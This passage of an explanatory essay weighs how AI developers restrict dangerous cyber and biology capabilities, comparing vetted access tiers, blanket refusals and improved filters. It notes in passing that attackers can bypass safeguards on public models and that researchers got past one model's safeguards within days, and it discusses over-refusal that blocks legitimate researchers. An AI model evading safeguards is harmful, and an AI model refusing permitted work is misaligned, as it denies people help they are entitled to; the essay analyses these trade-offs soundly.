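The table oversimplifies the problem. The first few months of a head start are more valuable than later ones because defenders can fix the worst flaws first. But attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the repair. Each new model will also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders would need a head start every time.

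### How soon rivals catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, unrestricted models with these capabilities could appear between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic benefits when people consider its model exceptional, although predicting a longer lead would have been more flattering.

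OpenAI has already caught up with Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and rated the new model's cybersecurity abilities "Critical". But OpenAI also limits who may use those abilities, so the release did not end defenders' head start, as a comparable model with public weights would have. The head start lasts until someone releases a comparable model without effective restrictions, which may take longer than it takes a rival to catch up.

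A company's other models can also have abilities similar to those of the model it restricts. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test with the same name but different tasks.) Restricting who may use Mythos 5.1 does not protect anyone from an attacker who can get past the safeguards on Opus 5.5.

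Critics can fairly say, then, that restrictions delay misuse by only months. Whether the delay justifies the restrictions depends on what defenders do with the time, and on whether developers lift the restrictions when it runs out. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, shutting out a freelance tester no longer protects anyone. Some harms can continue even after the restrictions are lifted. If a scan of a user's passport is stolen, a thief can use it until the passport expires, by which time the model it gave the user access to will probably be obsolete.

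### Refusing everyone instead

A developer could avoid vetting users by refusing dangerous requests from everybody. Users wouldn't have to prove their identity, and no company would gain an advantage over its competitors by being approved for access.

A general refusal would interrupt few sessions overall but could affect some users much more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the public model's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions spent planning holidays and writing letters, while a virologist might trigger the safeguards every time. Under a general refusal, the virologist could not get them lifted by giving evidence of good character.

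A vetted tier increases access for people who pass the vetting, as it did for the biologists Anthropic approved. Those who failed were no worse off than before. Many complaints about exclusion therefore apply even more strongly to general refusals, which shut out freelance researchers along with everyone else.

General refusals are also easier to attack, because anybody with an account can look for a way around them. A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Vetting reduces the number of people who can try this on the more permissive model, but the public version still has to rely on its filters.

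Still, the change to the biology filters in August shows that improving filters can sometimes help legitimate users more than vetting them. For every 1,000 biology requests that the old filters would have sent to a weaker model, the new ones let through about 850 without requiring proof of identity. If vetting then admitted the people behind one in ten of the remaining 150, it would release another 15 requests. Those 15 might include the most valuable research, which no filter could safely have let through for everyone. But a developer that introduces vetting before improving a crude filter makes hundreds of people prove who they are to ask harmless questions.
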